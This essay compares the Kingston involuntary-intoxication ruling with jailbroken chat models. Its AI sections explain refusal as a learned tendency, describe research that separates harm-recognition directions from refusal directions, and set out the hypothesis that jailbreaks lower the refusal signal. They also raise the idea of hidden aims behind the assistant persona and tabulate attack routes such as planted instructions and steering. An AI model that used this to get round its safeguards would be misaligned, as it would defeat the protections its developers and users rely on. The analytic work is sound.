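# Involuntary Intoxication, the Kingston Ruling and Jailbroken AI

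## The drugged defendant and the jailbroken model: what is being compared

Involuntary intoxication is intoxication that a person did not knowingly bring about. In the usual example, someone spikes a man's drink, and he loses his normal self-control and does something he would have resisted sober. He still knows what he is doing and means to do it. In *R v Kingston* (1994), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, held that a man in this position is guilty.

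Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude raise a similar question. Their developers use safety training to make them refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, so the same model can comply with a request it declined a minute earlier.

In each case, someone has interfered with an agent, and the agent has then done something it does not ordinarily do. The question is what the act shows about the agent. People say of the drugged man that it was the drug and not him, but also that the drug only let out what was already in him. They say similar things about jailbroken models.

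Courts do not try AI systems as defendants, though the people who build or use a model may have to answer for what it does. The legal questions are useful here for judging conduct. Judges have long distinguished between claims that ordinary talk about someone's "real self" treats as one, and we can ask their questions about a model without assuming that it is a person or that it deserves punishment.

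### What the prosecution has to prove, and three ways to answer it

To get a conviction, the prosecution must prove that the accused did the act alleged and, for most crimes, that he did it with a particular mental element, such as intention or recklessness. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, states this basic rule in *Criminal Liability* (2013), a summary for non-specialists. Lawyers call the mental element *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", but the translation is misleading because mens rea is only the state of mind that the definition of the offence requires. Lord Mustill, who gave the reasons in *Kingston*, said that "rea" refers to the criminality of the act and "not its moral character", in a passage that the European Commission of Human Rights quoted in *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997). Someone who kills a dying relative out of pity still has the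 mens rea for murder, because he intends to kill.

A defendant can answer the charge at three different points.

A drugged defendant can say that he never formed the intent. Thom Brooks, in *Involuntary Intoxication*, uses the Law Commission's example of a person who has been drugged by someone else and throws a brick at another person without realising at all that it might hit or frighten them. The thrower is not liable, because the offence requires that awareness. Brooks treats the drug as evidence that may help to prove the mental element was absent. A spiked drink is not a defence in its own right, and it is never enough to show that the act would not have happened without it.

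He can admit the intent and ask the court to excuse him. An excuse is a defence that clears a defendant even when the prosecution has proved the act and the required state of mind. The textbook chapter *Underlying Theories of "Excuse"* describes it as a claim that the actor did harm society but should not be blamed or punished for it. The Law Commission gives a clear example from the law of insanity, in which a man stabs another to death under the delusion that his victim is the devil in disguise. The prosecution may well be able to prove that he intended to kill, but he had that intention because of his delusion, and the insanity defence is open to him.

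Or he can accept that he is guilty and ask for a lighter sentence, which is called mitigation. The conviction stands, and the judge considers the circumstances only when deciding how much to punish him.

The man whose drink was spiked cannot honestly deny that he meant to do what he did. His case depends on whether he has an excuse or only mitigation.

### Disinhibition is not incapacity

Drink and drugs can do quite different things to a person, and the pleas open to a defendant depend on which of them happened.

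Disinhibition is weakened self-control in someone who still knows what they are doing and means to do it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Intoxication*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that if a spiked drink took away a man's inhibitions, so that he acted as he never would have sober, he is still guilty provided he could form the required mental element and did. The Court of Appeal reasoned in the same way in *R v Heard* (2007), which concerned a very drunk man who had sexually touched a police officer. The judges said that he may have done something he would not have done sober, and may not have remembered it the next day, but that neither fact would make the touching any less intentional. People can forget things they fully meant to do, so memory loss does not show that an act was unintended.

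Incapacity to form intent is much rarer. The example in *Heard* is *R v Lipman* (1969), in which a man who had taken hallucinogenic drugs killed a woman by stuffing bedclothes down her throat. He said he believed he was fighting for his life against snakes. If that is true, his movements were deliberate, but he did not intend to hurt a person. If someone had secretly given him the drugs, he could have denied the intent for murder.

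In automatism, by contrast, the person has no control of the body at all. The Law Commission's example is a driver who swerves into a pedestrian when a swarm of bees enters the car. Automatism is a defence to any crime if the loss of control was not the defendant's own fault, and once the defendant has produced enough evidence to raise it, the prosecution must disprove it. A drunk who stumbles into someone is in a similar position, but for the simpler reason that, in the Court of Appeal's words, "a drunken accident is still an accident". Under the prosecutors' guidance, disinhibition is not automatism.

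One way to tell these states apart is to ask whether the mind went with the act, a phrase that recurs in *Heard*. The disinhibited man's mind did. In *Lipman*, on the defendant's account, it did not, because his mind was on snakes. Nor did it in the car full of bees, where the driver's body moved by itself.

Courts are stricter with people who choose to get drunk or take drugs. Since *DPP v Majewski* (1976), voluntary intoxication has been no defence to crimes of "basic intent", such as common assault and manslaughter. It can still defeat a charge for a crime of "specific intent", such as murder, if the defendant was too intoxicated to form that intent.

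### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a large network to predict how a text continues, using huge numbers of books, articles, programs and conversations. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks David for a reference, not knowing that he is after the same job. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. The paper therefore compares a pretrained model to an author who has learned to write many characters, which it calls personas.

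A pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant by writing the assistant's lines in a document laid out as a dialogue with a user. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the network to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is the default persona, the assistant people meet when they open the program. *The persona selection model*, a plain-language account by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that it makes sense to discuss a persona's goals and values, just as it does to discuss Hamlet's psychology, without committing to a view about the machine underneath.

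A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. It is worth being clear that this is a learned tendency and not a lock. Post-training makes refusal the likely continuation for certain kinds of request, but the knowledge that would go into a harmful answer generally remains in the network. (Many companies also run separate filters that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. An input that merely gets past a filter shows nothing about the model's character, so the trained refusals are the ones that matter for the comparison.)

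A jailbreak changes which reply the model gives, but it does not seem to do so by making the model incompetent. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average benchmark loss of 33.1% for a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6. On that evidence, a capable jailbroken model looks more like the disinhibited man than like a man too intoxicated to act. The evidence is not decisive, because the defendant in *Lipman* was also physically capable but did not correctly understand what he was doing.

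To find out whether a jailbroken model has the equivalent of a correct idea, researchers examine its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. A direction is a pattern in this activity that tracks one concept. Researchers can measure or alter a direction, and they usually find it by comparing the activity that contrasting inputs produce. Marks and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which researchers found directions for the character traits "evil" and sycophancy, and showed that these patterns cause the matching behaviour.

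Two directions bear on jailbreaks. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and activity along it can be called harm recognition. The other leads the model to decline, and activity along it is the refusal signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions differ in some layers of the network, even though a safe model declines a request because it is harmful. The study worked mainly with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found the same structure across five model families. Where the directions are nearly at right angles, an input can change activity along one without affecting the other. *HARC* hypothesizes that certain successful jailbreaks do this, lowering the refusal signal whether or not harm recognition is present. If so, some jailbroken models answer a harmful request despite harm recognition, while others may answer without it. A court would treat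 two defendants who differed in this way very differently.

### Three accounts of what a jailbreak does

One possibility is that the jailbreak **removes a restraint**. The model was always able to write the harmful answer, post-training added a tendency to refuse, and the jailbreak switches that tendency off. This explanation doesn't involve any wish to do harm. A model whose refusal signal falls while its recognition of harm stays the same would fit this account well.

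Another is that it **exposes an existing intent** that the helpful assistant was hiding. Marks and colleagues discuss an extreme form of this idea, which people in the field picture as a "shoggoth", an alien creature, wearing a friendly mask. In this picture, the network has aims of its own and plays the assistant only because that serves them. They contrast this with a view in which the network is more like an operating system that runs the assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. They do not claim to know how completely personas explain a model's behavior, and Anthropic leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals that belong to no persona.

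Another possibility is that the jailbreak **produces a new character**. *Blind Compliance* (2026) argues this about jailbreaks that have the model take on another identity. According to the paper, the user gets the same post-trained model with a new identity prescribed for it. People who share these jailbreaks online tend to speak of freeing the model from its constraints. That language is misleading, according to the paper, because the jailbreak doesn't reveal a truer system. The argument concerns how to describe the interaction and draws on scholarship on coercive control. It would need measurements of models to support it.

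Marks and colleagues point out that some inputs that trigger forbidden behaviour are meaningless to a human reader, and it is hard to see why any character would be persuaded by them. They suggest that the network is still writing the assistant, but badly, and compare this to "intoxicating the story's author". This explanation is closer to impairment than to any of the three accounts, which is a reason not to expect one answer for every jailbreak.

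The drugged man's lost restraint is hard to separate from the desire it exposes, because when the drug weakens his self-control, he acts on a desire he already had. His lost restraint is therefore some evidence of what he wanted. A jailbroken model need not have any such desire, because the user who jailbreaks it normally supplies the task too, so its lost restraint is by itself hardly any evidence of what it "wanted".

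The accounts also imply different behavior. If a jailbreak only removes a restraint, the model should do what the user asks and nothing more. If it releases an aim the model already had, that aim should leave traces before any jailbreak and reappear under very different jailbreaks. If it creates a new character, that character should change with the identity the input prescribes. The new-character account, if right, also leaves some doubt about who is being judged. A defendant is plainly the same person who took the drink, but with a model one has to decide whether the agent is the network, the default persona, or the persona that was speaking.

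### The order of the questions

Brooks proposes a six-step procedure for deciding whether a defendant was involuntarily intoxicated, in which each step comes up only when the earlier ones have left the matter open. Order matters for the wider comparison too, since there is no point in arguing over an excuse for an intent that nobody formed. *Kingston* supplies the rule to be tested, and the questions after it are these:

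1. How did the altered state come about, and did the agent have any part in bringing it on?
2. Did the agent form the intent, or did the altered state prevent that?
3. What does a person's behaviour when intoxicated show about the same person sober?
4. Does a jailbreak release an aim that the model already had, or create one?
5. If an agent meant the act but had lost control, should that excuse it or only mitigate?
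6. What follows for the model, and for the user who jailbroke it?

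## The Kingston case: what the courts decided and why

### The plot and the trial

Barry Kingston was in a business dispute with a couple who hired Kevin Penn to get damaging information about him. Penn set out to blackmail Kingston, who was sexually attracted to boys. He lured a 15-year-old boy to his flat, secretly drugged the boy and invited Kingston over. Kingston indecently assaulted the boy while Penn photographed and tape-recorded him.

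Kingston claimed that Penn had drugged him too. He said that he would not have acted as he did without the drug, and that he remembered nothing of what happened. *Law Report* (Tan, 1993), a barrister's account of the first appeal for *The Independent*, mentions sedatives in Penn's flat and a tape on which Kingston wondered aloud whether he was falling asleep and asked Penn whether he had put something in his coffee. These remarks support the claim that Penn had given him something, but they are weaker evidence that the drug took away his self-control, because a man can feel sleepy without losing his inhibitions.

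The two men stood trial together at Lewes Crown Court in March 1992. Penn admitted the assault but denied drugging the boy, and the jury convicted him of that as well. At the outset, Kingston's lawyer asked the judge whether the jury could acquit Kingston if they found that he had meant to do what he did, but only because a secretly given drug had weakened his self-control. The judge said that there was no such defence at common law, the part of English law made by judges' decisions rather than statutes.

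The judge therefore told the jury to consider any effect of drugs when deciding whether Kingston had intended the assault. If he might not have intended it, they had to acquit. If they were sure he had, the prosecution had proved that part of its case, because "a drugged intent is still an intent". The judge also reminded them that not remembering an act afterwards is different from not intending it at the time.

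This direction meant that the jury never had to decide whether anyone had drugged Kingston. Jurors could convict whether they believed that Penn had spiked the coffee or thought the story was a lie, as long as they were sure of Kingston's intent. The jury convicted by ten votes to two, and the judge sentenced Kingston to five years in prison.

The higher courts were therefore deciding what the law would be if Kingston had taken a drug without knowing it and the drug had affected his self-control. There was no finding on either point, or on which drug it was.

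The judge also excluded evidence of a conversation with Penn, and this ruling came up again later. About two years before these events, Penn had boasted to a prosecution witness, whom the European Commission of Human Rights calls K.S., of using Valium in drinks to get boys to comply. Kingston's lawyer wanted the jury to hear this as evidence that Penn used drugs to manipulate people and not only to knock them out. The judge thought the conversation showed at most that Penn tended to drug boys, and nothing about how he treated grown men who were present.

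### The Court of Appeal: whose fault was the intent?

On 6 May 1993 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Lord Taylor, the Lord Chief Justice, gave the judgment. He accepted that Kingston had done the act and that the jury had found he formed the necessary intent, "drugged or not". The appeal was about where the intent had come from.

Lord Taylor said the purpose of criminal law is to stop people, by prohibition and punishment, from doing antisocial things they might otherwise do. The law does not make it a crime to have desires like Kingston's, but it does make it a crime to act on them, and it requires people who have them to hold themselves back. If Kingston failed to do so only because another person had secretly removed his inhibition, Lord Taylor said, convicting him would not serve the law's purpose.

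The rest of the argument is that the drug made Kingston lose his self-control, which led him to form an intent he would not otherwise have formed. Because someone else had given him the drug, on this view "the operative fault was not his", and the law should clear him.

This seems partly fair. On his own account, Kingston had controlled his desires, as the law requires, until Penn interfered. It would be odd to see no difference between him and a man who did the same thing sober.

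But Lord Taylor's phrase "sole reason" leaves out the desire. A drug that weakens self-control leads to this particular act only in someone who already has some desire to do it, so the desire and the drug were both necessary. Lord Taylor treated the desire as background because the law doesn't punish desires, and the drug as the cause because somebody was to blame for it. That may be the right way to allocate blame, but the chain of causes doesn't establish it by itself.

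He also went further than he needed to, saying that an intent formed in this way was not a *criminal* intent, so the intoxication had cancelled the mens rea. He could have said instead that Kingston had the mens rea for the offence but also had an excuse.

This mattered in practice because the prosecution always has to prove mens rea. Under Lord Taylor's rule, once a defendant had some evidence that his drink had been spiked, the prosecution would have to prove both that he formed the intent and that the intent was criminal despite the evidence of the drug. It is hard to see how a prosecutor would prove the second part, except by showing that there had been no drug or that it had made no difference.

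On this view the trial judge had wrongly kept the issue from the jury. The Court of Appeal was not certain that the jury would have convicted if he had let them consider it. It also thought that Kingston's lawyer should have been free to ask about the Valium conversation, which made an acquittal more realistic. English law then had a defence of involuntary intoxication for a little over fourteen months.

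### Lord Mustill looks for a basis in law

The Court of Appeal refused the prosecutor permission to appeal to the House of Lords but certified that the case raised a point of law of general public importance, and the Lords then agreed to hear it. The certified question was whether a defendant who did the act with the necessary intent could rely on involuntary intoxication as a defence and, if so, who had to prove it. On 21 July 1994 five judges ruled unanimously that he could not.

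According to Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, Lord Mustill saw an "instinctive attraction" in the idea that a system of deserved punishment should not punish people for acts that trace back to something outside their will. He also saw the appeal of the view that a lighter sentence was not enough. But he needed a legal basis for acquitting Kingston, and he could think of only three. The defence might follow from a general principle of criminal law, earlier cases might already have established it, or the Lords might create it.

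The Court of Appeal had relied on a principle that a person may be acquitted of an intentional act if he was not to blame for the circumstances that produced the intent. Lord Mustill said no such principle existed. *Involuntary Intoxication not a General Defence*, a summary of the case, quotes him as accepting that people would disapprove of the state of mind required for most offences, which is why "guilty mind" is often a fair description. But the prosecution does not have to prove that the state of mind deserves disapproval.

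This is what Lord Mustill meant when he said that "rea" does not refer to moral character. Lord Taylor had made a moral judgment about how Kingston came to have his intent, and had treated that judgment as deciding whether Kingston had the intent the offence requires.

Lord Mustill cited *Yip Chiu-Cheung v R*, which the Privy Council had decided five weeks earlier. In that case, an American undercover agent had agreed to carry heroin out of Hong Kong to catch the traffickers. The judges held that the agent had intended to commit the crime, however good his motives were, and that the man who planned it with him was therefore guilty of conspiracy. The agent had the mens rea, even though hardly anyone would say that he had a guilty mind in the ordinary sense.

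All this is a good answer to the claim that Kingston lacked mens rea, but not to the simpler claim that he had it and should go free anyway. English law does recognise some excuses of that kind, such as duress for someone who commits a robbery because a gunman will otherwise kill him. So Lord Mustill still had to ask whether judges had ever recognised a similar excuse for a man whose drink had been spiked.

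Two old texts seemed to help Kingston. One was a passage in the *Pleas of the Crown* by Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century Chief Justice, published in 1736, long after his death. Hale wrote that drunkenness is generally no excuse, but he made an exception for a person who, through a doctor's incompetence or an enemy's scheming, swallows something that brings on a "phrenzy". He said the law excuses that person just as it excuses anyone else in a frenzy.

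Lord Mustill did not accept Hale's passage as authority for the defence, and its wording supports him. Hale discusses drunkenness as a kind of madness and excuses a man who has lost his reason, whereas Kingston claimed to have lost his restraint. A man in a frenzy might not know what he was doing, and would then have an answer to the charge without any special rule about secret drugging.

The other text was *Pearson's Case* (1835). Pearson had beaten his wife to death with a rake handle, and his only defence was that he had been drunk. Mr Justice Park told the jury that voluntary drunkenness does not excuse a crime, but added that a person who is "made drunk by stratagem, or the fraud of another" is not responsible. Lord Taylor borrowed this phrase in the Court of Appeal.

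The judge's remark in Pearson's case is a weak foundation. Nobody had tricked Pearson into drinking, so the judge did not need the remark to decide the case. That makes it *obiter*, which means later judges do not have to follow it. It is also only one sentence long, and it leaves open whether a tricked drinker goes free because he could not form the intent or despite having formed it. Lord Mustill, quoted by Brooks, said that he could not rely on it for a modern law of involuntary intoxication.

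Lord Mustill also reviewed more recent cases, including two from Scotland in which someone had secretly drugged a man's lager. In *Ross v HM Advocate* (1991), the drugs were temazepam and LSD, and the man began screaming and lunging about with a knife. His state was much closer to Hale's frenzy than to that of a man who knows what he wants and stops resisting it. Lord Mustill concluded that the cases were not enough to establish Kingston's defence.

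The English cases on voluntary intoxication are harsh on people who choose to get drunk. Whether this supports leniency towards people who did not choose depends on what the harsh rule does. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on Intoxication* (1995) sets out two explanations that Lord Mustill gave for the rule in offences of recklessness. The first is that deliberately taking an intoxicant without caring what might happen substitutes for the mental element that the prosecution would normally have to prove. The second is that a defendant cannot rely on the absence of a mental element when his own actions caused that absence.

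Both explanations concern people who lacked the mental element, and allow a court to convict them anyway because they got themselves drunk. That rule does not cover someone whose drink was spiked, so he can argue that he lacked the mental element, and the prosecution has to prove that he had it. This protection does not help a defendant who did have the mental element, as Kingston did, and there was no further rule to excuse him.

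### Should the Lords have made a new defence?

The remaining option was to create a new defence, and Lord Mustill accepted that judges could do this in principle. No court had recognised a new general defence in modern times, he said, but the criminal law "must not stand still". Novelty alone was no reason to refuse if the step was practical, just and a matter for judges rather than Parliament. He then gave several reasons to think the step was impractical, and one to think justice did not require it.

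Lord Mustill began with irresistible impulse, an urge that a person cannot resist although he knows what he is doing. In English law, an impulse that comes entirely from within the person is no excuse, even though he may not be to blame for having it. Kingston's impulse, by his own argument, came partly from his own desires and partly from a drug. Lord Mustill asked how a court could excuse Kingston and still convict a man whose urge was wholly internal.

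Lord Taylor would presumably answer that Kingston was the victim of somebody else's wrongdoing, but this explains less than it seems to. If the drug had got into Kingston's coffee through a factory accident that was nobody's fault, his self-control would have been just as weak, and he would have been just as innocent of causing the problem. If he deserves an excuse when Penn spikes the drink, he seems to deserve one here too. The excuse then depends on the fault not being *his*, which is also true of the man with the internal urge.

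A better answer is that Kingston had a normal state to go back to, so he could claim that he would have controlled himself without the drug. The man with a permanent irresistible urge cannot claim this, because the urge is part of how he always is. The difference seems real, and a court could build a defence on it. But the court would then have to know what the defendant would have done without the drug, which raises Lord Mustill's next objection.

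To answer that question, he said, a jury would need witnesses to describe the defendant's personality and weaknesses, and experts to explain the potentially disinhibiting effects of a range of drugs. In Kingston's case, the experts would have had to say how an unknown dose of an unidentified drug had affected his ability to resist a particular temptation.

This difficulty is serious, but perhaps not decisive. English juries already hear psychiatrists disagree about self-control when someone charged with murder pleads diminished responsibility. Australia's federal criminal code includes a defence based partly on the Court of Appeal's ruling. *8.5 Involuntary intoxication*, the Attorney-General's Department's guide for lawyers, says this defence will almost always need expert evidence. It also says a defendant's past record is likely to matter, because he is in effect claiming that the conduct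 was out of character. Courts can therefore hold such a trial, but it is less clear that they can get the right answer, since nobody can test how the defendant would have acted sober.

(With a language model, researchers can do almost exactly that. They can send the same request many times with the jailbreak and without it, and compare the replies. Lord Mustill's worry about evidence is therefore much weaker for models, at least on the question of whether the altered state made a difference.)

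He was more worried about false claims. A defendant could say that someone must have spiked his drink, that he would not normally do such a thing, and that he remembers nothing. The drug might have left his body by the time he was arrested. Under Lord Taylor's rule, the prosecution would then have to disprove his story beyond reasonable doubt, often without any evidence against it.

The strength of this objection depends on who bears the burden of proof. Requiring the defendant to show that he had probably been secretly drugged, and that he would probably not have acted as he did otherwise, would shut out most invented stories. The second half of the certified question concerned this burden, but the Lords did not need to answer it once they had rejected the defence. Kingston's own claim was also better supported than most, given the tape, the sedatives and Penn's conviction for drugging the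 boy. The risk of false claims is a reason to design a defence carefully, but it does not by itself show that an honest defendant who could prove his story ought to be guilty.

Lord Mustill said justice did not require a defence because the judge could take the drug into account in the sentence. His whole position depends on this point. While a jury can only find a defendant guilty or not guilty, a judge can weigh the harm to the victim, the defendant's weaknesses and the effects of the drug, and choose from a wide range of sentences.

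This approach has much in its favour because loss of self-control comes in degrees. One man may have needed only a slight push, while another may have been almost helpless. A defence would force the jury to either convict or acquit each of them, but a sentencing judge can take that difference into account. In most cases the judge can even discharge a convicted person without any punishment.

The argument has limits. The judge still has to decide whether there was a drug and how much difference it made, so the same difficult evidence comes up at a later hearing. A mistake there may do less harm, because the judge can give partial credit. In some cases, though, the judge has no choice of sentence. In England the sentence for murder is life imprisonment, whatever the reason for the killing, although the judge can adjust the minimum time in prison. The Irish commissioners noticed the same problem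 in their own law, and made their recommendations on the assumption that the mandatory life sentence for murder would be abolished, so that a judge could take intoxication into account.

A man in Kingston's position who received no punishment would still be convicted of a sexual offence against a child. In Lord Mustill's view, the verdict records that the defendant did the act with the necessary intent, and the court should consider his moral position when sentencing. This answers the complaint that he is being punished too much, but not the complaint that he should not be called guilty at all, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks that a guilty verdict also expresses blame.

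Crosby (2010), in *Culpability, Kingston and the Law Commission*, calls the Lords' approach pragmatic. That seems right for this last part of the judgment, where the objections are mainly about running trials. It fits the earlier part less well, because Lord Mustill's point there was about what mens rea means, and would hold even if courts could establish every drug's effects with certainty. The Lords left open the possibility of such a defence, but indicated that it would need a statutory framework.

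### The desire that the drug released

Lord Mustill described the defence case and said that nobody was alleging that the drug had created Kingston's desire, only that it had "enabled it to be released". On this account, Kingston would ordinarily have controlled his desires, but the drug temporarily changed his mentality or personality and lowered his resistance until the desires were stronger than his control.

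In this description, Lord Mustill was summarising what Kingston's own side said had happened, and no jury had decided whether it was true. He used it to identify the case as one of disinhibition. He was not finding that the assault showed who Kingston really was, or that Kingston was guilty for that reason.

The rule about intent also does not depend on the defendant having had the desire before he was drugged. If a drug gave a man a completely new desire and he knowingly and intentionally committed a prohibited act because of it, he would have the mens rea on Lord Mustill's account, just as Kingston did. The modern rule, as the Crown Prosecution Service states it, covers both men because it applies where the defendant formed the mens rea "despite or because of the intoxication".

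The difference could still matter in a case where the drug created the desire, which *Kingston* did not have to decide. When Lord Mustill compared Kingston to a man with an internal irresistible impulse, he relied on the fact that Kingston's "innate drives" were part of the cause. That comparison would be much weaker for a man whose desire came from the drug, and a court might feel more pressure to create a defence for him. A judge would probably also give him a lighter sentence.

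Similarly, evidence that a jailbroken model formed something like an intent to give a harmful answer would not show where that intent came from.

### The end of the case

The Lords sent the case back to the Court of Appeal to deal with the remaining grounds of appeal. On 21 March 1995 Lord Taylor, now sitting with two different judges, gave judgment again and upheld the conviction. He held that, because there was no defence of involuntary intoxication, the trial judge had directed the jury correctly on intention.

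The Court of Appeal had said in 1993 that the jury should have heard about the Valium conversation, but it now said that the trial judge had made no error of law in keeping it out. The change makes sense if the conversation mattered only to the defence that the Lords had rejected. But Kingston's lawyer had argued at the trial that it also bore on whether Kingston had a criminal intent at all, and the jury had always been free to acquit him for lack of intent. Evidence that Penn spiked drinks would have supported that plea only slightly, since it would not show what a drug had done to Kingston's mind.

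Kingston then complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time screened cases before they could reach the European Court of Human Rights. One complaint was that his second appeal had been unfair because the judges had not warned his lawyer that they might reverse their ruling about the conversation. The Commission rejected it on 9 April 1997. It said that the earlier ruling had depended on the defence and that the lawyers had fully argued the point at the first appeal. It added that the Lord Chief Justice had presided over both appeals, so the second court knew the issues.

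Kingston also complained under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids a state from convicting someone of an act that was not a crime when he did it. He argued that English law had recognised a defence of involuntary intoxication at the time of the assault, and that the Lords had removed it afterwards.

The assault took place before Kingston's trial in March 1992, and the Court of Appeal did not announce the defence until May 1993, so Kingston could not have relied on its ruling. He had to show that the defence was already part of the law. The Commission accepted Lord Mustill's review of the old cases and found that it was not. It also pointed out that Lord Taylor had reasoned from first principles and had not claimed to follow an established line of cases. The Lords had therefore clarified the law without making a new crime, and the Commission unanimously declared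 the application inadmissible without having to decide whether a fairer legal system would have acquitted him.

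## Establishing how the altered state came about

The jury at Kingston's trial never had to decide whether Penn had drugged him. But courts often have to decide how a defendant became intoxicated, because the law is stricter with people who chose to drink or take drugs. Under the Public Order Act 1986, for example, an intoxicated person counts as aware of whatever he would have been aware of sober, unless he shows that the intoxication was not self-induced or came solely from medical treatment.

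### What counts as involuntary

A spiked drink is the easy case. The person did not know he was taking the drug, so he had no chance to refuse it.

If a person chooses to drink alcohol, his ignorance of its strength or effect does not make the intoxication involuntary. The Crown Prosecution Service takes this rule from *R v Allen* (1988). The rule seems reasonable for ordinary drinking, since everyone knows that alcohol can weaken judgment.

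The defendant in *R v Hardie* (1985) also knew what he was taking. He took Valium that no doctor had prescribed for him and then committed criminal damage. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Lord Justice Parker said there was no evidence that Hardie knew, or that people generally knew, that this amount of Valium could make someone aggressive or unable to appreciate risks. The trial judge should have told the jury to decide whether the drug had left Hardie unable to appreciate the risks and, if so, whether taking it was reckless. English law therefore distinguishes "dangerous" drugs such as LSD from "non-dangerous" ones such as Valium. Knowingly taking LSD counts as voluntary intoxication, but whether taking Valium does depends on what the person realised the drug might do.

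American courts have sorted the cases differently. Robert Altimus made an illegal left turn in Minneapolis in 1973, hit a garbage truck and drove away. He later broke a police officer's nose. He said that Valium, which a doctor had prescribed three days earlier for his back, had made him unable to control himself, and that he remembered nothing. The doctor testified that the drug could, rarely, cause overexcitement. The trial judge refused to tell the jury about involuntary intoxication, and the Minnesota Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Giving the court's reasons, Justice Kelly (1976), in *City of Minneapolis v. Altimus*, listed four kinds of involuntary intoxication:

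- Coerced intoxication, where someone forces the defendant to drink or take a drug. Courts have read this requirement strictly and hardly ever acquit on it.
- Pathological intoxication, which is a grossly excessive reaction to the amount taken, in a person who did not know that he was susceptible.
- Intoxication by innocent mistake, which includes trickery. In an Illinois case of 1915, a man killed someone after apparently taking cocaine tablets that another person had passed off as breath purifiers.
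- Unexpected intoxication from a prescribed drug, which was Altimus's own claim.

Belonging to one of these groups was not enough for an acquittal. Altimus also had to show that he did not know, and had no reason to know, that the Valium was likely to intoxicate him, and that it actually caused his state. Finally, he had to show that it made him temporarily insane, so that he did not know either what he was doing or that it was wrong. A man in Kingston's position, who knew what he was doing and knew it was wrong, would have had no defence in Minnesota either, even though someone had tricked him.

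Justice Rogosheske agreed that there should be a new trial but objected to the insanity requirement. He preferred the test in the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for American states, which also covers a person who lacks substantial capacity to "conform his conduct to the requirements of law". That could include some people who knew what they were doing but could not stop. The two judges agreed that Altimus's intoxication might have been involuntary but disagreed about what involuntary intoxication should excuse.

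### Brooks's six steps

Brooks arranges the English rules as a series of questions. The defendant has to produce some evidence that his intoxication was involuntary, and the court then asks:

1. Does the offence require proof of a mental element? If it does not, involuntary intoxication is irrelevant, unless it caused automatism.
2. Did the defendant have a "disease of the mind", the condition that English law requires for insanity? If so, he may have an insanity defence, but not a claim of involuntary intoxication. Alcohol dependence can count if it affected his ability to reason.
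3. Did he have the mens rea before he became intoxicated? If so, he cannot rely on the intoxication.
4. Did he take the substance for a proper medical purpose and as instructed? If so, the intoxication was involuntary.
5. Did he know that he was taking an intoxicant? If not, it was involuntary.
6. If he did know, could he appreciate the risks? If he could, it was voluntary. The exception is narrow, and Hardie is the main example.

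The third step is the most doubtful. Suppose a man decides to attack a rival, and a stranger spikes his drink on the way there. If he still knows what he is doing when he attacks, he has the intent, and the prosecution does not need to rely on his earlier plan. If the drug has made him believe he is fighting snakes, like the defendant in *Lipman*, he does not intend to hurt a person at that moment, whatever he planned earlier. Brooks says the drug does not end an intent the man already had. But the Crown Prosecution Service asks whether the defendant had formed the mens rea at the time of the offence, and in the snakes case it is hard to say that he had.

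English law has a rule that looks similar. Someone who gets drunk to find the courage for a crime cannot use his drunkenness as a defence. The reason seems to be that he planned the drinking as part of the crime, unlike a man whose drink a stranger spiked.

The same step also fits badly with *Kingston*. Brooks says that if the defendant formed his intent only after the drugging, "the operative fault" is not his. He takes this phrase from Lord Taylor's judgment, which the Lords reversed. Under their ruling, such an intent is enough for guilt.

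Suppose Kingston had no intent to assault anyone before he drank the coffee, and did not know it contained a drug. He would pass the third step and reach the fifth, where Brooks would find him involuntarily intoxicated and treat this as evidence for automatism. The finding of intoxication would be correct, but it would not help him, because he was disinhibited and disinhibition is not automatism.

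Brooks accepts the result in *Kingston* elsewhere in the article, saying that the law should not excuse an irresistible impulse just because it had an external cause. His procedure is consistent with *Kingston* if it is used only to decide whether the intoxication was involuntary, with guilt decided afterwards. It should then omit operative fault, which brings Lord Taylor's answer on guilt into the question of whether the intoxication was involuntary.

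In the fifth step, someone knowingly drinks a glass of wine, not realising that another person has added a powerful hallucinogen. According to Brooks, current English law treats this as voluntary intoxication because the drinker knew the wine was an intoxicant. He cites *Allen*, but the rule from that case is about misjudging what one has chosen to drink, and this drinker did not choose the hallucinogen. In Scotland, the defendant in *Ross* could rely on the drugs in his lager even though he knew he was drinking lager.

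The Law Commission's *Intoxication and Criminal Liability* (2009) proposed that courts compare what a person took knowingly with what he took unknowingly, and treat the intoxication as involuntary if the known part was insignificant. This seems a better rule, but it has not become law because the Government rejected the report's recommendations.

At the sixth step, Brooks limits the exception for sedatives to Valium and morphine, because those are the drugs in the decided cases. But Lord Justice Parker's reasoning depended on what Hardie and other people knew about the drug's effects, so it could cover another sedative, and could stop covering Valium as people learn more about it.

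Brooks would also add a seventh step for people who drink because someone threatens them, which is Kelly's coerced intoxication. Brooks admits that this is not current English law. It could also have an odd result, because duress is no defence to murder but automatism is, so a man threatened into drinking might escape a murder conviction by pleading automatism.

### Who altered the model, and where

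Jailbreaking is only one way to alter a model's behaviour. This table separates the methods by who makes the change and which part of the system they change. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training and keeps from one conversation to the next.

| Alteration | Who makes it | What they change | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak message | The user | The text the model reads | Persuasion or deception, sometimes a drug |
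| Planted instructions | A third party, through a web page or document | The text the model reads | A stranger tampering with something one was going to consume anyway |
| Words inserted in the answer | A user or developer with the necessary access | The record of what the model has written | Someone forging the start of a person's letter |
| Steering | Someone running the model on their own computers | Internal activity during a reply | A spiked drink |
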